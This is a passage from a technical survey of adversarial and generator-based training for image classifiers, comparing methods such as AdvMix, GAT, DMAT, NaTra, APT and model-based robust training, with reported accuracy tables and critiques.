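With small crops alone, the code recorded the background colour perfectly and none of the other factors. Cropping leaves both the background colour and the kind of object unchanged, so in theory the code should have contained both. The network apparently met its training objective using only the background colour, which was the easier of the two. Changing colours in the renderer worked much better than distorting them in the finished image, which is encouraging for methods that use a generator, although whoever chooses the changes still decides what counts as a nuisance.

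### New assumptions since 2025

Recent theory defines factors by their effects on the image instead of by statistical independence. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) takes this approach, as does *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, 2026), which requires different factors to change the image in orthogonal directions in the space of pixel values. If every combination of factor values can occur, and some technical conditions hold, this requirement identifies the factors without labels, even when they are correlated.

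This requirement can rule out the rotated code in the smile and brightness example. If a step in brightness changes the pixels more than a step in smiling does, the directions that mix the two are no longer at right angles. The requirement about combinations is also needed. A ball's position on a field can be given by two straight coordinates or by an angle and a distance, and both pairs meet the right-angle requirement. But on a rectangular field, the largest distances occur only toward the corners, so only the straight coordinates allow every combination.

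Simon and colleagues present their result as a challenge to the claim that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible, but it is compatible with the 2018 theorem, which allows for this kind of added assumption. It is less clear whether photographs satisfy the assumption. Brightening a picture raises all its pixel values, and a smile that uncovers white teeth raises some of them too, so the two changes are probably not exactly orthogonal.

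*Content-Style Identification via Differential Independence* (Timilsina, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when content and style directions are only roughly orthogonal. The data come from several collections with the same content but different styles, such as white digits on orange and green digits on black. If the angle between the directions can fall short of 90 degrees by up to ξ, the learned content code is still correct, but the learned style code can retain traces of the content. The size of these traces is at most proportional to sin ξ, which is 0.09 for 5 degrees and 0.5 for 30 degrees.

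Such traces would do AdvMix little harm. The content code determines the digit, so a new style code might change the colour unexpectedly but could not turn a 7 into a 3. A new style code can change the label when the fixed content code lacks something the label depends on. The theorem also requires each collection to have the same mix of content, which fails if, for instance, one hospital treats far more sick patients than another.

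Another approach uses the labels to remove label information from the shared code. Slavutsky, Beker and colleagues (2026), in *Variational Learning of Disentangled Representations*, train a classifier to predict the label from an image reconstructed from the shared code alone, and train the encoder to make this classifier fail. They report better separation than earlier methods on synthetic data, images and gene-activity measurements. With AdvMix, however, this could preserve a spurious correlation. If every 7 in the training set is green, colour predicts the label, so the encoder has to remove colour from the shared code. Colour would then be in the part that AdvMix keeps fixed, and AdvMix would never train its classifier on a 7 in another colour.

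### When factors are correlated in the training data

Spurious correlations also make disentangled codes harder to learn. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, give the example of foot length and body height. Most models draw the numbers in their code independently, so a disentangled one would generate many tall people with tiny feet, who hardly ever appear in the data. A model that mixes the two factors can fit the data better, and Träuble and colleagues prove that only an entangled code can match a correlated distribution exactly.

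Researchers tested this with 4,260 models. In one experiment, they correlated an object's size with the viewing angle. Under the strongest correlation, a model typically used one number in its code for the shared trend and another for departures from it, so replacing either number would change both size and angle. The average entanglement score for the two factors rose from 0.08 without correlation to 0.38, while the median for other pairs of factors stayed at about 0.09.

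Some extra information removed much of the entanglement. With 100 labelled examples, a simple linear correction lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.17, and training on paired images often gave perfect disentanglement. A model with an entangled code could also reconstruct combinations of size and angle that had never occurred in its training data, so a generator may be able to produce unusual combinations even if its code is entangled.

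This result is awkward for AdvMix, which is intended for data with spurious correlations. But the models in these tests had no built-in separation between size and angle, whereas StyleGAN's layers do separate shape from colour. In the coloured-digit experiments, the generator learned from digits whose colours strongly predicted their labels, and recolouring them through its last layers still improved the classifier. Relying on the layers to separate a smile from the lighting on a cheek would be riskier, because both affect the same small area of the face.

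### Why the search makes leakage worse

Label leakage means that changing the nuisance code sometimes changes the correct label. Suppose this happens for 2% of random codes. RandMix then trains on a wrong label 2% of the time. AdvMix starts from five random codes, and the chance that at least one of them changes the label is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%.

The search is biased toward these cases. If a classifier gives the correct answer a probability of 0.95 for every variant, its loss is 0.05 when the original label is still correct and 3.0 when the label has changed, so the search selects a mislabelled variant whenever it finds one. The gradient steps can raise the 9.6% further by moving a code toward values that weaken the smile.

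Leakage probably affects some images more than others. If a tenth of the faces have faint smiles and 20% of codes change the label of each one, the overall rate is still 2%. With RandMix, these faces keep the correct label 80% of the time, but AdvMix finds at least one label-changing code for 67% of them. Most of AdvMix's training images of faint smiles could then have the wrong label. The effect is partly self-limiting, because as the classifier becomes less confident about faint smiles, correctly labelled variants will also have a high loss.

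Further training cannot remove the conflict. Suppose that one variant of a smiling face is identical to one variant of an unsmiling face. Whatever probability of smiling the classifier assigns to that image, the average worst-case loss for the two faces is at least ln 2, or about 0.69, the same as if it gave each label a probability of one half. If the variants are instead mixed at random and that image appears 2% of the time for each face, it raises the lowest possible average loss by only 0.014.

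Leakage does not seem to have been severe on CelebA, since AdvMix raised accuracy on unmodified photographs for all four attributes. It might still explain some of the failures under perturbation, particularly for attribute 4.

### The dispute over coarse layers

Gowal and colleagues keep StyleGAN's early layers fixed because these may affect the label. Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training*, reply that coarse changes of style do not alter the label, giving gender as an example, and they vary the layers at every scale. The answer depends on the task. Karras and colleagues' description of the layers suggests the following for faces:

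| Task | Layers 0–3: pose, face shape, general hair style, glasses | Layers 4–7: smaller facial features | Layers 8–17: colours and fine texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | Mostly safe to change | Affect the label | Mostly safe |
| Wearing glasses | Affect the label | Probably safe | Mostly safe |
| Gender, as labelled from a photograph | May affect the label | May affect the label | May affect the label |
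| Hair colour | Safe | Safe | Affect the label |
| Skin condition | Mostly safe | Probably safe | Affect the label |

Glasses are a clear counterexample to the general claim by Poursaeed and colleagues. The example they give is also doubtful, because people judge gender partly from face shape and hair style.

Gowal and colleagues replace the entire nuisance code with a new random one and then adjust it slightly, whereas Poursaeed and colleagues start from an image's own code and move each style value by about 0.004 per step. They usually take two to ten steps, so the total change is at most about 0.04. They note that limiting the number of steps allows them to use coarse changes. A small adjustment to the early layers may well leave a person's apparent gender unchanged, while replacing those layers' codes could produce a different person.

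Even small adjustments may change the label of a picture of a room. Poursaeed and colleagues say that the early layers of a bedroom generator control the camera's viewpoint, the middle layers control the furniture, and the late layers control colours and materials. They also observe that changing the style can add or remove objects in a scene. Viewpoint and colour are nuisances when the task is to name the type of room, but furniture is not. A generator trained only on bedrooms would reduce the risk, since all its images should show bedrooms.

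Gowal and colleagues were right to fix layers 4 to 7 for a smile detector, because those layers help shape the mouth. Fixing layers 0 to 3 as well was probably overcautious, and it excluded changes of pose. User studies can test such choices by asking people to label the altered images.

### Changes the generator never learned

The opposite failure occurs when the perturbation set leaves out changes that happen in use. One cause is a fixed layer, as with pose. Another is a gap in the generator's training data. A generator trained without faces lit by a coloured street lamp, for example, probably cannot produce that light.

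AdvMix handles changes that the generator rarely produces much better than changes it never produces. Training on CelebA's roughly 163,000 photographs, with five random codes per photograph in each of 20 passes, uses about 16 million codes. A kind of lighting that the generator produces once in 1,000 draws would therefore appear about 16,000 times. Random draws would not produce lighting that the generator never learned, and gradient steps that stay within 0.03 of a random code are unlikely to reach it. Mixing codes can create new combinations, such as a familiar digit in another digit's colour, but only from shapes and colours that the generator can already produce.

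Adding more layers to the nuisance code would cover more changes but also increase the risk of leakage. Leakage is easier to notice than missing changes, because people can see in the generated images that a smile has disappeared. Missing changes do not show up in a test that uses the same generator. Suppose 5% of the photographs in use have lighting that the generator never learned, and the classifier gets half of these wrong. This adds 2.5 percentage points to its error rate in use but does not affect its error rate on generated variants.

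## Other ways of searching a GAN: all layers, attribute directions and weights

AdvMix can't change anything its fixed layers control, such as pose. Later methods search more of the generator, so they need another way to keep the label correct. Generative Adversarial Training (GAT), by Poursaeed and colleagues, searches every layer of StyleGAN and keeps the changes small to preserve the label. The same group had already described the search in *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2019), which appeared at about the same time as the AdvMix paper.

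### Small changes at every layer

Besides a latent code, each StyleGAN layer receives a grid of random numbers, called noise, which affects only fine details of the image. GAT changes both this noise and the style values, the scales and offsets that a layer computes from its code. It works as follows:

1. Generate an image from a random code.
2. Find the class that the classifier considers least likely for this image.
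3. Choose a group of neighbouring layers. Move each of their style values by 0.004, or each of their noise values by 0.1 or 0.2, in the direction that makes the least likely class more likely.
4. Repeat step 3 until the classifier changes its answer. If ten steps are not enough, discard the image.
5. Train on equal numbers of unmodified and altered images.

With s for the style values, ℓ for the least likely class and n for the noise, one step is

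s ← s − 0.004 · sign ∇ₛL(f(dec(s, n)), ℓ)

GAT starts from generated images, so it does not need the slow inversion of every training photograph. It stops searching as soon as the classifier misclassifies the image, as AdvMix's pseudocode also can. Because GAT takes small steps, its final images lie just past the classifier's decision boundary.

Poursaeed and colleagues set the ten-step limit to avoid unrealistic images. Fooling a classifier took about seven to nine steps on average with style changes and four to six with noise, so the limit must exclude some style changes, specifically those that need the most steps to fool the classifier.

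A generated image has no human label. If the generator makes only one category, such as bedrooms, that category can serve as the label. Otherwise the label has to come from a classifier, whose mistakes would enter the training data.

To check the labels, Poursaeed and colleagues showed paid workers 4,800 altered pictures of scenes, cars and cats. Three workers labeled each picture from a list of categories. The majority chose the intended label for 98.7% of the pictures with style changes and 99.7% of those with noise changes. The workers also judged 70.8% of the pictures with style changes to be real photographs, compared with 74.7% of StyleGAN's unaltered pictures.

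The leakage rate of about 1.3% is low, but that may be partly because a kitchen is hard to turn into a bedroom with a few small steps. The study did not include faces, so it doesn't show whether changes to the early layers preserve a person's apparent gender.

For segmentation, where a network labels every pixel, GAT uses a generator called SPADE, which draws a picture from a map that marks each region as, for example, sky or road. GAT keeps the map fixed and changes only the numbers that control how SPADE renders it. Because the map is also the correct answer, keeping it fixed protects the labels more directly than a small step size does.

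### What GAT improved

GAT raised accuracy on unmodified images in every task that Poursaeed and colleagues tried. Accuracy at classifying ten kinds of scene from LSUN, a large photograph collection, rose from 88.9% to 89.5%. Gender classification accuracy on CelebA-HQ, a set of 30,000 high-resolution celebrity faces, rose from 95.7% to 96.2%, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 96.1% to 96.5%. Segmentation accuracy rose from 67.9% to 69.1%.

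Each of these gains is small enough that repeating the same training might change the result by as much, and the published results don't include repeated runs. Chance is a less likely explanation, though, because the gains are all in the same direction.

Stopping the search early does not by itself produce such a gain. When Poursaeed and colleagues trained on norm-bounded perturbations with at most two steps, LSUN accuracy fell to 88.4%, and with five steps it fell to 87.8%. Training on the AC-GAN images of Song and colleagues also lowered accuracy, by 1.1 to 1.4 points on digits, house numbers and faces. Poursaeed and colleagues suspect the AC-GAN images were less realistic.

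They also tested GAT under a distribution shift, by training a classifier to tell cars from cats on LSUN and then testing it on ImageNet photographs of cars and cats. GAT raised accuracy from 94.2% to 94.7% on LSUN and from 91.4% to 92.0% on ImageNet. The classifier was therefore slightly more accurate on both datasets, but its accuracy still fell by 2.7 points from LSUN to ImageNet, compared with 2.8 points with ordinary training.

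The benefit was larger against other attacks. The next table gives accuracy on LSUN scenes. The spatial attack warps the image, the recolouring attack changes its colours, and the perceptual attack limits how much the internal features of a network may change. AdvProp trains with norm-bounded perturbations and normalises clean and perturbed images separately.

| Training | Unmodified | Spatial | Recolouring | Perceptual | Norm-bounded | GAT | Average over attacks not used in training |
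|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAT | 89.5% | 47.8% | 52.3% | 28.9% | 39.4% | 78.4% | 42.1% |
| Norm-bounded | 81.2% | 5.1% | 37.9% | 2.8% | 56.7% | 6.3% | 13.0% |
| AdvProp | 89.4% | 6.0% | 38.5% | 3.5% | 57.6% | 7.8% | 14.0% |
| Spatial | 76.3% | 66.0% | 4.1% | 2.2% | 3.1% | 5.4% | 3.7% |
| Recolouring | 88.6% | 0.4% | 60.7% | 1.7% | 7.3% | 4.7% | 3.5% |
| Perceptual | 72.4% | 46.3% | 42.5% | 30.1% | 40.1% | 18.3% | 36.8% |

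Poursaeed and colleagues report an average of 22.7% for AdvProp, but that includes the norm-bounded attack that AdvProp trains on. Without that attack, the average is 14.0%.

Training on an attack gave the best protection against it, except on the norm-bounded attack, where AdvProp did slightly better. GAT did best overall, with perceptual training close behind. On the three attacks that neither method had trained on, GAT averaged 46.5% and perceptual training 43.0%. The two differed most on unmodified images, where perceptual training reached 72.4%, 17 points less than GAT. Variety in the training images seems to matter, since GAT covers changes from fine noise to the layout of a room, while the single-attack methods each cover one type.

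### Searching the code and the pixels together

Lin, Lau and colleagues (2020), in *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness*, combined a latent search with the usual pixel search. They trained a StyleGAN on 69,480 ImageNet photographs in ten broad classes, inverted the photographs, and replaced each one with its reconstruction. Every image in the resulting dataset, OM-ImageNet, therefore has an exact latent code, which let them study the combined search without the errors that inversion introduces.

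Their method, Dual Manifold Adversarial Training or DMAT, adds two worst-case losses for each image:

min over θ of Σᵢ [ max over ‖δ‖∞ < ε of L(f(dec(wᵢ) + δ), yᵢ) + max over ‖λ‖∞ < η of L(f(dec(wᵢ + λ)), yᵢ) ]

Here δ changes the pixels by at most 4/255, and λ changes each number in the latent code wᵢ by at most 0.02. DMAT has no separate nuisance code, so only the small limit on λ keeps the label correct. The searches in the last two columns of the following table started from reconstructions and took 50 steps.

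| Training | Reconstructions | Original photographs | Under pixel search | Under latent search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.72% | 67.21% | 0.00% | 0.26% |
| Pixel search | 73.31% | 71.08% | 38.88% | 7.23% |
| Latent search, one step | 80.77% | 79.15% | 0.03% | 20.19% |
| Latent search, five steps | 78.10% | 73.88% | 0.25% | 27.53% |
| DMAT | 77.96% | 74.72% | 37.86% | 20.53% |

Training with only one of the searches protected the network mainly against attacks found by that same search. DMAT, which uses both, kept nearly all the robustness of pixel training and was 4.7 percentage points more accurate on unmodified reconstructions. It also did better against attacks that neither search covers. For example, under an attack that adds fog where it does the most harm, accuracy was 31.8% with DMAT and 19.8% with pixel training.

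Pixel training hardly helped against latent searches in the GAT and DMAT experiments, but it helped a good deal in the AdvMix experiments on faces. This may be because the AdvMix classifiers received images of only 64 × 64 pixels and chose between two classes.

On original photographs, one-step latent training beat ordinary training by 12 points. But Lin and colleagues trained every network on reconstructions, so the ordinary network's score of 67.21% reflects the harm from switching to photographs at test time. A network trained on photographs would have been a fairer comparison.

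Lau, Liu and colleagues (2021), four of whom had also worked on DMAT, made such a comparison on CIFAR-10 in *Interpolated Joint Space Adversarial Training for Robust and Generalizable Defenses*. Accuracy on unmodified images was 94.7% with ordinary training, 84.2% with pixel training and 82.8% with DMAT, so DMAT no longer had an accuracy advantage over pixel training.

Lau and colleagues attribute much of DMAT's weakness to inexact inversion. They tested this with a flow-based generator, which is invertible by construction, so every image has exactly one code, which reproduces it perfectly. They searched the code and the pixels together and trained on the result. With a GAN, the network reached 76.4% accuracy on unmodified images and 47.0% under a pixel search. With the flow-based generator, it reached 82.8% and 53.2%. Inexact inversion lowered both figures by about six points, probably because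 the network had learned from reconstructions that differed visibly from real photographs.

They also tried training without the pixel search, which by itself lowers accuracy on unmodified images. The CIFAR-10 figures they list show how much of the benefit requires a search:

| Training | Accuracy on unmodified images |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% |
| mixup | 95.9% |
| Random changes to the latent code | 96.3% |
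| Searched changes to the latent code | 96.6% |
| Searched changes to the latent code, with mixup | 96.9% |

Random changes account for 1.1 points of the gain, and the search adds another 0.3. All three latent methods used flow-based generators, so the usual problem of inverting the generator did not arise.

### Moving along attribute directions

NaTra, the method in *Adversarial Training with Natural Transformation* (Wang, Nepal and colleagues, 2021), divides the latent code into directions instead of layers. It trains an encoder to find a photograph's latent code in a single pass, then adjusts the generator slightly to reproduce the photographs better. To find the directions, it draws many random codes and identifies the main directions in which they vary. One direction turns the head, another changes the lighting and background, and a third makes the face rounder. A person can inspect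 each direction with a slider and decide whether it is irrelevant to the task.

This could give finer control than AdvMix's split. For instance, a smile detector could train on turned heads, even though the layers that turn the head also affect the shape of the face. But an automatically discovered direction may change more than one attribute, and Wang and colleagues do not report a user study of the labels.

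They also set a separate radius for each image:

1. Search within a small distance of the image's code.
2. If the classifier still gives the right answer, increase the distance by a fixed amount and search again in a later round of training.
3. Stop when the classifier makes a mistake or the distance reaches a cap.

An image that the classifier barely gets right therefore receives only small changes. Larger changes are more likely to affect the label, so NaTra also makes the label less certain as the radius grows. If the weight for uncertainty is 0.1 in a two-class task, the target probability for "smiling" falls from 1 to 0.95 on average.

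Wang and colleagues report these accuracies on CelebA-HQ. NaTra-OL is a version that represents each photograph with one latent code instead of several.

| Training | Smiling | Gender | Glasses | Identity | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.16% | 90.32% | 96.82% | 75.87% | 79.76% |
| Norm-bounded | 84.28% | 91.41% | 95.86% | 75.69% | 79.81% |
| mixup of latent codes | 84.28% | 90.41% | 96.91% | 75.69% | 79.81% |
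| Random changes to the code | 86.12% | 91.56% | 97.12% | 76.16% | 81.79% |
| NaTra-OL | 85.65% | 92.29% | 97.56% | 76.21% | 79.47% |
| NaTra | 86.33% | 93.10% | 98.11% | 77.02% | 80.18% |

These numbers have serious problems. The NaTra-OL figures for glasses, gender, smiling and age match, to two decimal places, the four that Gowal and colleagues published for AdvMix. The AdvMix figures came from a smaller network and a different version of the dataset, and 92.29% was the accuracy for smiling, not gender. If each figure could have fallen anywhere in a one-point range, the chance of four matches would be one in 100 million.

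Wang and colleagues also list AdvMix among the methods they compare, but their results have no row for it. AdvMix's published figures may have been mislabelled as NaTra-OL's. If so, the face results contain no measurement of NaTra-OL on those four attributes, and no AdvMix result from the same experiment.

The rows for norm-bounded training and mixup of latent codes also have identical values for smiling, age and identity. Wang and colleagues describe NaTra's advantage over norm-bounded training as about 8%, but the largest difference in their results is 2.25 points.

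Even taken at face value, the results are only limited evidence that the search helps. Random changes to the code beat NaTra by 1.6 points on age and came within 0.2 points of it on smiling. On LSUN, NaTra beat random changes by 0.9 points for cats and 2.2 for cars. Choosing directions individually is still a reasonable idea, but this experiment is not good evidence that it improves on AdvMix.

### Changing the generator's weights

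The methods so far keep the generator fixed, or nearly fixed, and search its inputs. *Assessing Neural Network Robustness via Adversarial Pivotal Tuning* (Christensen, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues, 2022) searches the generator's weights instead. Its method, APT, builds on pivotal tuning, an inversion method that finds the best latent code for a photograph and then adjusts the generator to reproduce the photograph more exactly. APT adjusts the generator so that the image it produces also fools a classifier.

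They used StyleGAN-XL, which can generate all 1,000 ImageNet classes and takes the class as an input. For each photograph, they hold the latent code fixed and change the weights to reduce

L_APT = L_rec + λ₁ · L(f(x̂), c) + λ₂ · L_real

Here x̂ is the generated image. L_rec measures its distance from the photograph, in pixels and in a network's features, and includes a penalty for changing what the generator makes from nearby codes. The middle term rewards images that the classifier assigns to a randomly chosen wrong class c. L_real uses StyleGAN-XL's discriminators to penalise images that look generated. The search stops when the distance from the photograph reaches a limit, which the team set to 0.2 because larger values could change the class.

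APT therefore protects the label much as norm-bounded training does, by keeping the image close to the original. Its distance matches human perception better than a pixel norm does, so it allows changes such as a missing rope on a ship or a different colour on a crab's tail. The method does not identify which factors are irrelevant to the label.

To check the labels, Christensen and colleagues had 25 people name the objects in images made from 40 photographs:

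| Images | Correctly named |
|---|---|
| Real photographs | 95% |
| APT with StyleGAN-XL | 90% |
| APT with a diffusion model | 85% |
| Pixel search on StyleGAN-XL's reconstructions | 42.5% |
| Latent search with StyleGAN-XL | 12.5% |

APT's images were nearly as recognisable as real ones, at 36 of 40 (90%) compared with 38 of 40 (95%). The latent search, which followed Lin and colleagues, left only five recognisable.

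Poor inversion probably explains much of this failure. People could name fewer than half of the objects even after a norm-bounded pixel search, which rarely hides what an object is. This suggests that the reconstructions were often unrecognisable before the search. GAT's latent search preserved the label far better, but it started from generated images and used 12 categories instead of 1,000.

### Why fine-tuning on APT images helped so little

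APT lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained for robustness with PRIME from 77.1% to 57.7%. Christensen and colleagues then altered 50,000 training photographs with APT and fine-tuned the network on them. They did the same with two attacks that make barely visible changes, the usual pixel search and SSAH. To test the fine-tuned network, they ran each attack against it again on 3,000 new photographs.

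| Fine-tuned on | Under APT | Under pixel search | Under SSAH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.7% | 2.4% | 0.7% |
| APT images | 60.2% | 2.5% | 1.0% |
| Pixel-search images | 51.2% | 3.0% | 0.8% |
| SSAH images | 54.6% | 2.3% | 1.0% |
| All three | 56.5% | 3.0% | 0.9% |

Fine-tuning on APT images raised accuracy under APT by 2.5 points, about twice the standard error of the difference if the two tests were independent. Training on all three kinds of image lowered accuracy under APT by 1.2 points and raised it by less than one point under the other attacks, though Christensen and colleagues say that it improved performance.

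The pixel-search results suggest that the training procedure was a bigger problem than the images. Adversarial training against pixel searches is known to work well, but here it raised accuracy under a pixel search only from 2.4% to 3.0%. Christensen and colleagues made the images once, against the original network, rather than repeating the search after every change to the weights. Fine-tuning could therefore replace the network's original weaknesses with new ones.

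Repeating the search would have taken a lot of computation, because APT needs about five minutes per image. For 50,000 images, that is more than 4,000 hours, although many processors can share the work. The experiment therefore does not show how much proper adversarial training on such images would help.

### Face recognition and edits that are too large

*StyleAT* (Shapira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) uses pivotal tuning in a way that takes less computation. It adjusts the generator before training so that it reproduces the training photographs well, then searches only the latent code during training. The task is face verification, in which a network predicts whether two photographs show the same person. The search changes one photograph so that the network no longer rates the two faces as similar.

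Training combines unmodified photographs, photographs edited by a three-step latent search, and edited photographs with an added pixel perturbation. Preparing about 52,000 pairs of photographs took nine days on one graphics processor, and each training run took four days on eight processors.

On 216 pairs from LFW, a standard test set, StyleAT raised a ResNet's accuracy under a 30-step latent search from 70.8% to 84.3% for medium edits and from 39.5% to 50.7% for the largest ones. On 156 pairs from VGG-Face, accuracy under the largest edits rose only from 34.6% to 35.3%. Accuracy on unmodified LFW pairs went from 99.1% to 99.5%, a difference of one pair.

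The pixel perturbations helped mainly against DiffPrivate, a diffusion-based attack not used in StyleAT's training. Including them raised accuracy under the strongest DiffPrivate attack by 9.3 points, but changed accuracy under the latent search by only about one point in either direction. This agrees with Lin and colleagues' finding that training on pixel and latent searches protects against different attacks.

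However, the edits used in training were too large. Shapira and colleagues asked 181 people whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. Participants recognised about 85% of matching pairs without edits, 64.8% with the smallest edits, 48.2% with medium ones and 33.2% with the largest, which is the size StyleAT trains with.

People would therefore say that the edited face belongs to someone else in two out of three such pairs, but the pairs are labelled as the same person in training. The network without StyleAT was already slightly better than people at this edit size, although the comparison is rough because people found even the unmodified pairs difficult. Shapira and colleagues describe the largest edits as a stress test, which is reasonable for evaluation, but training on them teaches the network to ignore differences that people use to tell faces apart. The network may then accept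 strangers who look alike as the same person, though using the most similar wrong face as a counterexample during training should limit this.

### Why the gains differ

These are the reported gains in accuracy on unmodified images and the share of errors that the training removed. Lin and colleagues' results are for reconstructions.

| Training | Task | Ordinary | After training | Errors removed |
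|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAT | LSUN, ten scenes | 88.9% | 89.5% | 5% |
| GAT | CelebA-HQ, gender | 95.7% | 96.2% | 12% |
| GAT | CIFAR-10 | 96.1% | 96.5% | 10% |
| Lin and colleagues, one step | OM-ImageNet, ten classes | 74.7% | 80.8% | 24% |
| Lin and colleagues, five steps | OM-ImageNet, ten classes | 74.7% | 78.1% | 13% |
| Lau and colleagues, with mixup | CIFAR-10 | 95.2% | 96.9% | 35% |

AdvMix removed between 6% and 30% of the errors on its four face attributes, using a five-layer network and small images. The benefit does not always shrink as classifiers improve, although comparing these results with GAT's on much larger networks might suggest that it does. On CIFAR-10, Lau and colleagues started from 95.2% accuracy and still removed a third of the errors.

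The amount of training data may matter more. Stutz and colleagues found that latent adversarial training helped most when there were few training images. GAT's results fit this pattern. Its smallest improvement was on LSUN, which has millions of photographs, while CelebA-HQ and CIFAR-10 have tens of thousands. If the pattern holds, generated variants partly make up for missing data, and the benefit should shrink as the real training set grows. Three small gains are weak evidence for this, though, and none of these methods has shown a gain in ordinary accuracy on all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

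Lin and colleagues provide better evidence on the strength of the search, because they compared one-step and five-step searches under the same conditions, including the same limit on the size of the change. The five-step search increased the network's robustness to latent attacks from 20.2% to 27.5%, but lowered its accuracy by 2.7 points on reconstructions and 5.3 points on photographs. Norm-bounded training on LSUN also gave lower accuracy with five steps than with two.

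A thorough search may lower accuracy because the network has to use more of its capacity on rare cases, or because the search finds more variants whose label has changed. A larger network would address the first cause, and a smaller perturbation set would address the second. Asking people to label the images from both searches would help to distinguish the two causes.

AdvMix searched more thoroughly than GAT or DMAT, with five random starts and seven steps from each, and still improved accuracy. Fixing the early layers may have made this possible by keeping the smile in place. A method that searches the whole code doesn't have this protection, so it has to keep its changes small.

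## Learning the variation from data: lighting, weather and viewpoint

The GAN methods can only search for changes that the generator happened to learn from a general collection of images. Someone who wants a classifier to cope with snow can instead collect snowy pictures and train a network to add snow. Robey and colleagues call such a network a model of natural variation. It takes an image x and a short list of numbers δ, which controls how the weather looks, and returns an altered image G(x, δ). The classifier's weights θ then have to solve

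min over θ of E₍x,y₎ [ max over δ in Δ of L(f(G(x, δ)), y) ]

where Δ is the allowed range of δ. Norm-bounded training is the special case in which G simply adds δ to the pixels. A known formula, such as the one for rotation, can also serve as G. For snow, Robey and colleagues learn G from examples.

### Translating clear images into snowy ones

The training data are two collections of unlabelled images, one clear and one snowy. The same scene does not have to appear in both. Robey and colleagues use MUNIT, an existing image-translation network with an encoder and a decoder for each collection. An encoder splits an image into a content code, which should describe the scene, and a style code, which should describe the conditions. The two collections share one space of content codes but have separate style codes. Translation takes three steps:

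1. Encode the clear image and keep only its content code.
2. Draw a snowy style code at random. This is δ.
3. Pass both codes to the snowy collection's decoder.

MUNIT learns to translate images by reducing four kinds of error. The first is the difference between an image and the decoder's reconstruction of it from its own content and style codes. The second and third are the differences between the content and style codes used to make a translated image and those recovered by encoding that image. The fourth measures how well a discriminator can tell translated images from real snowy ones, as in a GAN.

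MUNIT is trained without labels, so a translated image keeps its label only if the content code preserves the information that determines it. This could fail if the two collections differ in content. For example, if stop signs were much more common in the snowy collection, the discriminator would reward translations that turned other signs into stop signs.

The resulting G is easy to search. The encoder finds an image's codes in a single pass, without a slow inversion. The style code has only two numbers for small images and eight for ImageNet photographs, compared with 5,120 in AdvMix's nuisance code for faces.

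The classifier's robustness depends heavily on the quality of the translations. Robey and colleagues saved eight versions of MUNIT, between 10 and 4,000 steps into its training, and used each to train classifiers for SVHN, a dataset of house-number images. The earliest version produced noise, and the classifier trained with it was about as robust as an ordinary one. Robustness rose as the translations improved.

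### Random draws, the worst of several, or a gradient

Robey and colleagues compare three ways of training with G. All three also train on the original image.

- Model-based data augmentation (MDA) draws k random values of δ for each image and trains on all k variants.
- Model-based robust training (MRT) draws k random values and trains on those with the highest loss.
- Model-based adversarial training (MAT) starts at δ = 0 and takes k gradient steps that raise the loss, keeping δ within its range.

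MRT searches less thoroughly than this description suggests. In the published pseudocode, it adds up the losses over a batch, usually of 64 images, and keeps the draw with the highest total. If the losses are independent and normally distributed, the highest of ten draws is about 1.5 standard deviations above the average. Choosing separately for each image would therefore raise the loss per image by about 1.5 standard deviations, whereas choosing whole batches raises it by only 1.5 / √64, or about 0.19, so MRT is close to random sampling.

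The next table gives accuracy on bright SVHN images after training on dark ones:

| k | MDA | MRT | MAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.7% | 81.2% | 81.9% |
| 5 | 81.1% | 81.7% | 75.6% |
| 10 | 81.1% | 82.6% | 75.7% |
| 20 | 80.3% | 83.2% | 79.9% |
| 50 | 79.7% | 82.5% | 76.3% |

When k is 1, MDA and MRT are the same algorithm, so the 0.5-point difference between them is a rough measure of chance variation. Twenty draws improved MRT by 2.0 points, while more gradient steps made MAT worse. Robey and colleagues suggest that a longer search finds more challenging variants. Another possible cause is that MAT always starts from the same δ and so produces less varied images than AdvMix, which starts from random codes.

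They also tested the three algorithms on seven shifts in brightness, contrast and weather, using house numbers and two collections of traffic signs. Average accuracy was 49.0% with ordinary training, 68.5% with MDA, 69.4% with MRT and 64.2% with MAT. MAT was still the best on three of the seven shifts, including bright traffic signs, where it led by 14 points. Most of the gain came from having a model of the variation at all, and three random variants per image were enough to get it.

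### Traffic signs and ImageNet-C

These averages need careful interpretation because G was trained on unlabelled images of the target condition and the ordinary network was not. Robey and colleagues also tested ADDA, a domain-adaptation method that had the same unlabelled images, but it did worse than ordinary training on six of the seven shifts, so outperforming ADDA shows little.

Another experiment gave the advantage to the baselines. CURE-TSR is a collection of traffic signs with weather and other effects at levels from 0 (none) to 5 (a blizzard, in the case of snow). MUNIT learned from unlabelled images at levels 0 and 2, and MRT then trained a classifier on labelled images at level 0. The baselines trained on labelled images from both levels. At level 5, the accuracies were:

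| Effect | Ordinary training | Norm-bounded training | MRT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 60.9% | 61.8% | 70.7% |
| Haze | 47.5% | 53.4% | 70.1% |
| Loss of colour | 78.8% | 64.9% | 89.4% |
| Rain | 66.9% | 60.5% | 74.8% |

MRT beat the better baseline by 8 to 17 points, even though it had less information. At level 3, which is closer to what every network had seen, its lead was 0.1 to 8 points. Varying the style code may have produced a wider range of conditions than the level-2 images contained. The same picture can appear at several snow levels, which implies that software added the snow and that the experiment does not test real blizzards.

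For ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet photographs with computer-generated corruptions, MUNIT learned each corruption from photographs of ten classes. The classifiers trained on clean photographs of 50 other classes and were tested on corrupted photographs of those same 50 classes. AugMix, the third method in the table, trains classifiers on mixtures of standard image transformations.

| Corruption | Ordinary training | AugMix | MDA |
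|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 20.9% | 1.1% | 31.1% |
| Contrast | 41.1% | 0.7% | 50.0% |
| Brightness | 26.9% | 0.6% | 53.0% |
| Fog | 8.7% | 29.1% | 24.6% |
| Frost | 16.3% | 29.5% | 36.0% |

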